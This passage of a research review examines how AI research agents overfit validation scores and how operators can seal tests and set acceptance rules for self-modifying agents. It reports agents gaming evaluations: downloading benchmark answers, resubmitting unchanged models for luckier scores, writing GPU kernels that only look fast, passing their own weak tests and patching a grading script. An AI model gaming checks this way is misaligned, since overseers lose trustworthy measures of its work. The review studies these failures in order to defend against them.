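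In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) gave agents 24 hours and one H200 processor for each of 22 competitions. The agents' programs estimated their own accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The agents used this estimate to decide which program to improve next and which to submit. The best agent won a medal in 47.7% of its attempts.

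The researchers then calculated that the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method, if each agent had submitted the program with the best test score. The agents had often written a program that would have won a medal and then submitted a different one.

The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what the agents lost through poor validation, because part of the gap can come from luck on the test set. Suppose an agent has written 50 equally good programs, each slightly too weak for a bronze medal. A few will score above the threshold on a particular test set by luck, and anyone who can see the test scores will pick one of those. A perfectly accurate validation score would show only that the programs are equal, so the agent could not use it to find the lucky ones.

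*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) reports a smaller difference for agents running in the same software. At each step the agent proposed 15 candidates, and the software chose one to pursue. Runs without guidance reached a final score of 0.684. Choosing by the candidates' validation scores raised this to 0.748, and choosing by their test scores raised it to 0.759. For deciding what to try next, validation scores provided about 85% of the benefit of test scores.

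### How AIRA2 closed most of the gap

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (*AIRA2*, 2026) looked for the causes of the gap and built a new agent to remove them. The earlier agents reported their own scores, so an agent could do well in the search by making its score look good. They also used the same validation data to guide the search and to pick the final program. Each program could split the data differently, so a weak program could win with an easy split. Some scores were also wrong because of bugs in the agents' code or because the software misread the programs' output.

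One bug occurred in a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a user had preferred, or whether the two tied. The agent's code stored the true outcomes as words but set the scoring function's labels to the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches, so it returned a log loss of 0.0, a perfect score, regardless of the predictions. No later program could beat that, so the search kept ranking an unremarkable program as the best.

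AIRA2 uses a procedure that the researchers call Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

1. Before the search, the operator divides the labelled data at random into a training part (80%), a search part (10%) and a selection part (10%). Every program gets the same division.
2. The agent sees the labels of the training part only.
3. When the agent submits a program, separate software runs it and returns its score on the search part.
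4. After the search, the software picks the final program by its score on the selection part, which has played no role until then.

The researchers ran AIRA2 three times on each of 30 competitions, with and without this procedure. They measured percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants the agent would have beaten.

| Running time | With the procedure | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
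| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives somewhat smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. If the runs are independent, each difference in the table has a 95% margin of error of 10 to 11 points, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. Without the procedure, two extra days of searching produced no improvement.

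To see how much of the problem was overfitting, the researchers compared picking the final program by its score on the search part with picking it by its score on the untouched selection part. If the agents had overfitted to the search part, the selection scores should have led to clearly better picks, but the difference was marginal. Picking by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points, and some of that would have been luck on the test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the decline that earlier work blamed on overfitting.

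This is good evidence that agents can reuse a fixed, hidden set for 72 hours with little harm. It doesn't show which fault caused the earlier damage, because the experiment removed self-reported scores, changing splits and visible labels at once. The researchers also argue that overfitting would have made test results fall over time, but they kept rising. That argument is weaker, since half of a search's gains can come from luck while its test results still rise. They add that overfitting may become a problem when agents have more computing power.

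### Overtuning without agents

Conventional software has long searched against validation scores too, trying many settings of a learning method, such as the learning rate or model size, and keeping the ones that score best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines how often this leaves the user with a worse model than one the search had already found.

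Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the settings with the best validation score after $t$ attempts, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be the error of settings $\lambda$ on new data. Overtuning is

$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*),$$

the difference in error between the current leader and the best of all the leaders so far. It differs from the generalization gap, which compares a single model's errors on two datasets. Suppose three settings lead in turn:

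| Leader | Validation error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 20% | 21% |
| Second leader | 17% | 18% |
| Final leader | 15% | 19% |

The final leader has a generalization gap of 4 points, but overtuning is only 1 point. The search could have gained 3 points but gained only 2. If the final leader had a 22% error on new data, the user would have done better to keep the default settings. A large generalization gap does no such harm if it is about the same for all the settings, since their order doesn't change.

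The researchers reanalysed the records of seven published studies, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had gained almost nothing on new data. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% showed severe overtuning, meaning the search ended with a worse model than it started with. The rate of overtuning varied greatly between studies, from almost none in one to more than half of the runs in two others.

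These searches tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, without reacting to earlier scores, so the severe cases came only from picking the best of many noisy results. An agent that does badly on new data may therefore have done only what a random search would do.

Two earlier findings that Schneider and colleagues describe seem to contradict AIRA2. In a study of 118 datasets, drawing a new random split for each attempt improved the final models, while AIRA2 keeps one split throughout. Reserving extra data for the final choice made the models worse, yet AIRA2 does this too. But in those tuning experiments, ordinary software calculated every score correctly. The agents in the AIRA2 comparison wrote their own validation code, so changing splits may have hurt them less than errors in that code. Reserving data also leaves fewer examples for training, which matters more when the dataset is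 small, and the AIRA2 results suggest that reserving it helps little.

### Scoring frozen versions once

In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' gains in validation score carry over to test molecules. Their agents tried to improve predictions of 36 properties, such as how quickly the liver clears a drug, drawn from three collections of benchmarks. In each search, the agents could change only the features (how the software describes molecules), only the model (the learning method) or only the training data. They made about 100 attempts per search on the TDC collection and aimed for 30 on MoleculeNet and Polaris. Afterwards, the researchers froze the version with the best average validation score, retrained it and scored it once on test molecules whose labels the agents had never read.

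The table gives the average relative improvement over a strong baseline, so 0.041 means 4.1%.

| Collection | What the agents changed | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 properties) | Features | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| | Model | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| | Data | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| MoleculeNet (10) | Features | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| | Model | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| | Data | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Polaris (4) | Features | 0.028 | −0.014 |
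| | Model | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| | Data | 0.022 | −0.019 |

The researchers also picked the kind of change with the best validation score for each property. This combined system kept 24% of its validation gain on TDC, 41% on MoleculeNet and 64% on Polaris.

On TDC, the model search had the largest validation gain of the three searches but lost more than nine-tenths of it on the test set. Ning and colleagues attribute this to picking the best of 100 attempts on small validation sets. If the attempts were equally good and independent, the best would look about 2.5 standard errors better than average. Luck could therefore explain the 0.038 loss if the average over 22 properties had a standard error of about 0.015, which is plausible for small datasets. But the gap was already present in the first version they saved, when picking among many attempts had presumably had less time to inflate the validation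 score. The validation and test sets contained molecules with different core structures, which may account for part of the gap.

The data search on Polaris failed for another reason. The agents added measurements from other laboratories, which raised the validation score but lowered the test score. A filter had removed every test molecule from the added data, so leaked answers were not involved. The researchers suspect that the outside measurements came from a different kind of assay. A bigger validation set of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

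*Automating ML for Science* reports much better results when agents could not access the test data. After the pilot in which agents gamed 5 of 12 tasks, the researchers rebuilt their testbed, which covers 20 scientific benchmarks. They reproduced each paper's published result, repaired the data splits and removed the test data from the agents' workspace. Each agent had 12 hours and eight H200 processors to improve on the published model. A separate agent then ran the submitted models on the test data, and another looked for cheating.

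Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published models by an average of 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex by 4.4%. The auditor flagged no runs. Agents from three model families rechecked half of the runs and found nothing either, although they had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. Sealing the test was one of several changes since the pilot, so it may not be the only reason no cheating was found. Clear metrics and fixed splits also give an agent less reason to invent its own evaluation.

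On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the published model. This result overstates the agents' advantage, because if all four agents and the published model were equally good, the best of the four would beat the published model about 80% of the time. Each agent's average doesn't have this bias, but a few large gains dominate the averages. Two benchmarks account for more than half of Opus's 10.4% average gain, and its average gain on the other 18 was about 5.4%. Most of the improvements came from routine engineering, such as tuning learning rates or using larger models.

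*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks under a similar rule. The agents saw only validation scores for 100 steps, and then the software tested the best version once. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the metric, the validation gain and the test gain differed by an average of 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent, while average test gains ranged from 0.132 to 0.193. These differences ignore direction, so a run that gained more on the test than in validation counts the same as one that gained less. Average overfitting was therefore at most this large and probably smaller. An agent that kept every improvement had a middling average difference of 0.033, so the simplest hill climbing was not the most prone to overfitting.

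### Agents that choose their own evidence

Real projects often have no operator to supply a validation score, so the agent has to decide what to test. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, studied this by asking coding agents to write programs that play games. One was an unpublished dungeon game in which a number called a seed determines the layout. The agents could practise on any number of seeds and stop at any time. The researchers then tested the finished program, and nearly every earlier version, on 80 hidden seeds.

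Testing on new seeds took the agents only seconds, yet in 65 of 91 sessions the final check included none. The agents' measurements while they worked were not consistently too high or too low, but 18 of 21 final claims were higher than the result on the hidden seeds.

Huang and Xiao also examined whether agents had abandoned versions better than their final ones. On all 80 hidden seeds, the best version in a typical session beat the final one by 0.05 on the game's scoring scale. But they had used the same seeds to pick the best version and to measure its lead. When they picked it on half of the seeds and measured its lead on the other half, the typical lead fell to 0.01, so most of the apparent loss was luck. The 9 to 13 points on MLE-bench come from the same kind of comparison and would probably shrink too.

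In a further experiment, the researchers paused sessions partway and continued each one twice. One copy kept checking its work against the seeds it already had, and the other received new ones. With Claude Fable 5, the copy with new seeds did better in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 20.1). Three other pairs did not finish. If the copy with new seeds had done worse in all three, a result at least that favorable to new seeds would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

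Two other models in the experiment showed no benefit from new items. Claude Opus 5 was already winning nearly every game when the sessions split, and several of the Claude Sonnet 5 copies never used the checks they were given. New items evidently help an agent only if it can still improve and looks at the results.

### Reducing measurable alignment failures

A sealed test on similar items cannot show whether an agent has improved what its benchmarks are meant to measure. This matters most when the goal is to make a model safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, researchers at Anthropic had agents work on ten safety problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model. The agents saw each method's scores on three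 to five benchmarks but none of the test examples.

The researchers scored each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline}}.$$

They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares before taking a root. A method that achieves 60%, 60% and 0% scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. So the agents could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

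The gains held on measures the agents had not optimized. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, a tool that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The retrained models did better on almost every problem and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

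Petri provides the cleanest evidence because the researchers selected nothing by its Petri score. They had used the separate benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to try on Petri and on the larger models, so it served as a validation set for that decision. The variety of benchmarks was probably essential, since the agents that tuned against a single prompt-injection benchmark produced a method that hardly worked on two others.

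In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the 65% is a validation result. The researchers also warn that their agents' best scores in the main study are too high, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. This favors the agents in a comparison with 28 human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

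### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who scored the versions | Length of search | Validation data | Loss on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | The agent | 24 hours | Cross-validation on the training data | At most 9–13 points of medal rate |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | The operator | 72 hours, eight processors | 10% of the labelled data | At most about 4 percentile points |
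| Ning and colleagues, TDC | The operator | About 100 attempts per search | 20% of mostly small datasets | 76% of the combined gain |
| Ning and colleagues, Polaris | The operator | About 30 attempts per search | 20% of the training data | 36% of the combined gain |
| Zou and colleagues | The operator | 100 steps | Varies by task | At most 0.025–0.045, beside test gains of 0.132–0.193 |

The units differ, so the rows allow only a rough comparison. Access seems to matter most. In the AIRA2 experiment, the same agent did 15 to 20 points worse when it handled its own scoring.

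Hiding the labels also works only if the agent cannot find them elsewhere. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, it beat the best published result on 11, but their audit found that only 6 of those 11 results were clean. On one set of financial questions, the agent downloaded the answers from the dataset's public website and scored 100%, compared with a best published result of 78%.

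The inflation also depends on the size of the validation set. If 100 independent versions are all 80% accurate, the best will score about 7 points above its true accuracy on 200 validation items, but only 1.4 points above it on 5,000. This helps explain why the small molecular datasets lost so much, while the compression experiments by Bertran and colleagues, with at least 5,000 validation items per task, showed no visible overfitting.

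A longer search does much less harm by itself. Trying 1,000 versions instead of 100 raises those errors only to about 9 points and 1.8 points. Measurements on conventional tuning software are mixed. Schneider and colleagues cite one study that found no link between the number of attempts and the gap, and another that found the gap growing when the software used earlier scores to choose its next attempt. Search length also can't explain the differences among the molecular results, because all three TDC searches made about 100 attempts, yet the data search kept 41% of its gain and the model search kept 7%.

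### Matching the remedy to the fault

Ordinary selection error happens even when every score is correct and no one has done anything wrong. To correct for it, the operator can reduce the noise with more validation items or repeated runs, then freeze the winning version and score it once on new items. If several versions score too closely to separate, the operator can keep the simplest.

More items don't help when the measurement is wrong. The bug in the chatbot competition would have produced a perfect score even on a million examples. The operator should write the scoring code, run it outside the agent's workspace, and test it on predictions whose score is known. For example, giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one-third must produce a log loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The faulty code would have returned zero, so this check would have revealed the bug.

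Guarding against deliberate exploitation requires limiting what the agent can access and auditing what it did. Even correct scoring code gives invalid scores if the agent has downloaded the answers. In the alignment study, the researchers caught rule-breaking in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". These agents were deliberately exploiting ordinary selection error. The operator can prevent this by returning the stored score for an unchanged model or by averaging the scores from all its runs.

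An operator who sees a suspicious gain can narrow down the cause by rescoring the frozen version. If the gain disappears when the operator's own code scores that version on the same items, the agent's measurement was wrong, by accident or by design. If the gain holds there but disappears on new items from the same source, the cause is luck or the agent's access to the old items, and the operator should be able to tell which from the agent's code and download log. If the gain also holds on the new items and disappears only on data from elsewhere, as may have happened with the outside measurements on Polaris, the agent has improved at a narrower task than the operator had in mind.

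## Accepting or rejecting an agent's changes to itself

A research agent is a program, so it can hill climb on itself by changing its own prompts, memory or search method. In a search on a single task, a version that scores well by luck may lead the developer to make one poor final choice. When the agent changes itself, each accepted change becomes the base for the next, so later changes build on any mistake.

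If a test wrongly accepts 5% of useless changes, it will accept about five of every 100 useless proposals. If the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of the 100 is over 99%. A harmful change passes less often than a useless one but does more damage if accepted. It also lowers the baseline for the next proposal, so a change that only undoes the harm counts as an improvement.

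A lucky score can also block real progress. If a version with a true accuracy of 75% is recorded at 77%, a later version with a true accuracy of 76% will usually fail to beat that score. Running both versions again for each comparison avoids this.

The common rule of keeping any change that raises the score is much looser than 5%. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that revised their own prompts, scoring each revision on the same 40 mathematics problems. The models' answers varied randomly, and no large improvement was available. Each run still accepted an average of 13 to 21 changes, depending on the model, and 72–100% of them brought no gain on 120 other problems. That is too few problems to tell a tiny gain from none, so the true share of useless changes may be lower. The smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started.

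### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite the code of another for eight days. In each of 99 rounds, the editing agent read the earlier versions and their grades and rewrote the best one so far. The new version then worked on a fixed set of tasks in machine-learning engineering, combinatorial optimisation and the design of agent software. Every version had the same budget for each task.

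The rewritten agent saw only a public score while it worked. The system then graded its solutions on private data and made it the new base if its average private grade was the highest so far. Across three such runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current version on the public score, so the system would have accepted them if it had used that score instead.

However, the editing agent saw the private grades and used them to plan its next rewrite, so they were not a sealed test. The rule also set no minimum for how much a rewrite had to raise the grade. The main run accepted seven rewrites and raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. These counts are weak evidence of progress, because if all 100 versions in a run were equally good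 and their grades differed only by luck, about four versions after the first would still set a new record. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single falsely accepted rewrite can derail the rest of the search.

The human-designed agent did the editing throughout the main run. To test whether an improved agent would also be a better editor, the researchers used version 47 as the editor in three further runs and the human-designed agent in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the human-designed agent, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

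### What transfer to outside benchmarks shows

Stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used for selection: ALE-Bench, WeatherBench 2, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, and the single task from WeatherBench 2 was to improve a physics-based weather model. The table gives average scores with standard errors; higher scores are better.

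| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-designed agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the seven rewrites together did more than fit the selection tasks. Its advantage over the human-designed agent is less general. It clearly beat that agent on ALE-Bench, where the human-designed agent did no better than the starting agent. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are within the noise, and the large lead on WeatherBench 2 comes from only three runs of one task.

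The outside benchmarks tested the accepted rewrites together, so their scores can't show whether each one helped. Only ALE-Bench shows a gain from version 47 to version 85, so there is little evidence that the last two accepted rewrites helped. Version 85 also contains a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, it had never changed a choice. An operator could find changes that don't help by removing one accepted change at a time and testing again.

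Transfer also has limits. Three of the four benchmarks involve the same kinds of work as the selection tasks, and the gain may depend on the underlying language model. Version 85 scored within one standard error of the starting agent on MLE-Bench when Claude Fable 5 replaced Gemini 3 Flash.

A fifth benchmark, KernelBench, measured how often the agents gamed a score. It times small programs for graphics processors in isolation, so an agent can write one that is fast in the test but slow or broken in real use. The researchers put each program into a model's training loop and counted it as gaming if it crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for version 85 and 39% for the human-designed agent. With only 38 cases, the last two differ by three programs. A low rate means little unless the agent also produces useful speed-ups, because an agent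 that never sped anything up would score 0%.

### A separate error limit for each change

ZayxShawn proposes a stricter acceptance rule based on betting. The software runs the current and changed agents on the same items and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, on each remaining item, bets half of what it has that the changed agent is the one that succeeded. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The software accepts the change when the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight wins, and rejects it if the items run out first.

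If the change doesn't improve the agent, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. This holds even though the software stops as soon as it reaches 20. In the experiment with no large improvement available, the rule accepted less than one change per run on average. When ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction for the agent to remove, the rule accepted the removal and no other change.

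The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so the rule may still accept about five out of 100 useless changes. The proof also doesn't cover changes that the agent designed after learning from the same items.

### One allowance for a run on reused items

The REUSE harness of Sun and colleagues, which reuses hidden items and returns only its decisions, limits the risk for a whole run. Like ZayxShawn's rule, it uses only the items on which exactly one of the two agents succeeds. If there are $M$ of these and the changed agent succeeds on $n_+$ of them, the harness computes the probability of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin, $\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(M, \tfrac12) \ge n_+]$. It accepts the change if this probability is at most half of the comparison's share of the total risk. If several changes pass, it takes the one with the largest measured gain.

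The other half of the share is used for a lower bound on the size of the gain. The harness adds these bounds to a running total that the agent doesn't see.

Suppose the changed agent wins 130 of 200 disagreements. A fair coin would give at least 130 heads in 200 flips less than once in 50,000 tries, so the change passes in the first round. In round 20, after three accepted changes, the same result would fail even with one proposal per round, because the limit on that probability is then about 3 in a billion. The limit shrinks this fast because the total allowed chance of error is divided among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to that point.

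With a total risk of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement and that total progress is at least the running total. This holds only if the hidden items are drawn independently from the task distribution and affect the search only through the decisions to accept or reject changes.

In the experiment with the classifier of forest types, 30 runs with 2,000 hidden items gave these results:

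| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes | Not real improvements | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight proposals, if it raises the score | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| A 5% test for each proposal | 193 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% divided evenly among 1,600 possible comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE gained far more than the evenly divided test. Most of the advantage seems to come from combining small changes before testing them, and probably not from how REUSE divides the risk. Its agent built up a draft using 20,000 development examples and, in a further set of runs, submitted it to the hidden items only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues tried a version that tested one proposal in every round, it accepted only 30 changes in 30 runs, fewer than the evenly divided test did.

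### One allowance for a run on new items

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also limits the risk over a whole run, but it uses new items for every change. It allows for a biased grader too, for instance a language model that prefers the changed agent's writing style. The operator decides in advance which measures should improve and by how much, and which other abilities the agent must not lose. The procedure for each change is then:

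1. Freeze the changed agent.
2. Draw a new audit sample of $n$ items, and have the ordinary grader score both the changed agent and the version it is compared with.
3. Draw a separate calibration sample of $m$ items, and have both the ordinary grader and a more trusted one, such as a panel of people, score the two versions.
4. Compute a cautious estimate of the gain,

$$L = \bar{d} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}} - \left(\bar{w} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e)}{m}}\right),$$

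where $\bar{d}$ is the changed agent's average lead in the audit sample and $\bar{w}$ is the average amount by which the ordinary grader exaggerated that lead in the calibration sample.

5. Accept the change for a limited trial if $L$ reaches the required gain on at least one main measure, no protected ability may have fallen by more than its tolerance, and the agent obeys fixed rules such as limits on its access to tools.
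6. Make the change permanent if the trial succeeds.

For the $j$-th change and $R$ measures, the error share is $e = 3\alpha/(\pi^2 j^2 R)$, where $\alpha$ is the total risk. Each measure uses this share twice, once for each sample. Because the shares shrink in proportion to $1/j^2$, their total never exceeds $\alpha$, however many changes the agent proposes.

The procedure compares the changed agent's scores on the main measures with the current agent's, but its scores on the protected abilities with those of a fixed older version. This prevents small losses in the protected abilities from accumulating. If each change could lower a protected score by one point relative to the version before it, 20 changes could lower it by 20 points. With a fixed reference, the total loss stays within one point until the operator replaces the reference.

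The chance of ever accepting a change that misses these targets is at most $\alpha$ if the items are independent, both samples come from the intended population, and the trusted grader is right. The evidence so far comes from a simulation with no real agent. With a strongly biased grader, a rule without calibration accepted a harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated runs, while the full procedure never did. When the calibration sample misrepresented the grader's bias, the full procedure accepted a harmful change in all 3,000 runs.

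### Twenty proposals and a two-point gain

Suppose an operator expects 20 proposals, accepts a total risk of 5% and tests each proposal on new items. An even division gives each test a share of 0.25%. Suppose also that a change is worth two points and that the changed and current agents disagree on 10% of items, so the changed agent wins on 6% and loses on 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the test needs about

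$$n = \left(\frac{z_e\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}}{g}\right)^2$$

items, where $d = 0.10$ is the rate of disagreement, $g = 0.02$ is the gain, and $z_e$ is the number of standard errors that luck exceeds with probability $e$. For a share of 0.25%, $z_e$ is 2.81 and $n$ is about 3,300.

| Division of the 5% | Share for this proposal | New items needed |
|---|---|---|
| None: every proposal gets 5% | 5% | 1,500 |
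| Even | 0.25% | 3,300 |
| Shares shrinking with $j^2$, first proposal | 3.0% | 1,800 |
| Shares shrinking with $j^2$, twentieth proposal | 0.0076% | 5,400 |

Dividing the 5% evenly among the 20 proposals takes about 66,500 items in total. Giving every proposal the full 5% takes less than half as many, but if all 20 are useless, there is a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Giving each successive proposal a smaller share is for an operator who doesn't know how many proposals to expect.

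The formula for $L$ would need about 120,000 items per proposal, even without the calibration sample, to make detecting the two-point gain almost certain, compared with about 7,900 for the coin-toss test. It needs more because it allows for the two agents disagreeing on every item.

Reusing hidden items requires fewer of them. With one proposal per round, REUSE could detect the gain in round 20, after three accepted changes, with about 11,000 items in total. But the operator has to hide the scores and the failed items from the agent for the whole run.

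### When a loose test is the better choice

A strict test keeps out errors, but it also rejects small real gains. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals. Ten of them each add half a point, and the other 90 each cost a tenth of a point. The operator tests each one on 2,000 new items, again with 10% disagreement. These are the expected results:

| Rule | Good changes kept | Bad changes kept | Net effect |
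|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any rise | 7.6 of 10 | 40 of 90 | −0.2 points |
| 5% for each proposal | 1.7 of 10 | 3.3 of 90 | +0.5 points |
| 5% divided among 100 | 0.05 of 10 | 0.03 of 90 | +0.02 points |

The strictest rule accepts almost no bad changes, but it also makes almost no progress. If the 90 bad changes were harmless, the best rule would be to accept every change that raises the score, for a gain of 3.8 points. This may be why the loosest rule in the forest experiment finished level with REUSE despite 75 false improvements. Operators can use a loose test if mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, but they shouldn't then claim that each accepted change was an improvement. Where a mistake could weaken a safety measure, missing a half-point gain is usually less harmful than accepting a bad change.

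Testing on more items doesn't always get a small gain accepted. Betting half of the money at each step makes money in the long run only if the changed agent wins more than 63% of disagreements. The two-point change wins 60%, so ZayxShawn's rule would reject it more often than not, however many items the operator supplied. Betting a smaller share would solve this, but large gains would take longer to confirm.

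### When the agent writes its own tests

All these procedures assume that somebody other than the agent controls the measurement. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, gave that control to the agent. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari games, one per game, and could revise both the programs and their tests over ten rounds. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in a hidden evaluation.

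Six of those 15 were at the minimum score in Pong, where random play does only slightly better. The hidden evaluation also changed how the games responded to commands, which the agents could not have known, so part of the gap comes from the difference in conditions. But an agent that misunderstands a game will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its tests, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

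Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what such tests can achieve. Let $a$ be the chance of rejecting a harmless change and $b$ the chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

$$a + b \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV},$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how differently the two kinds of change show up in the evidence the agent can see. If harmless changes pass the agent's tests 98% of the time, harmful ones pass 95% of the time and the agent has no other evidence, $a + b$ is at least 97%, whatever rule the agent applies.

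In the game Breakout, a rule that let the agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them lowered the average final score for four of six models. Comparing the changed program with the current one in a hidden test, and telling the agent only whether its change was accepted, raised the score for all six. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score rose from 7.9 to 30.0.

These runs did not all have the same number of proposals. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers, four models averaged 7.7 points without protection, 13.9 when the software used the agent's own tests but restored the old program after a failure, and 15.4 with the hidden comparison. Most of the gain therefore came from restoring earlier versions, and the hidden comparison added a little more.

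Even with an outside test, the agent must not be able to change the grader. Version 85 in the Weco AI experiment includes a patch for one task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but a change like this can raise an agent's grade without making it better at research. The operator should make such repairs and then regrade both versions with the corrected script.
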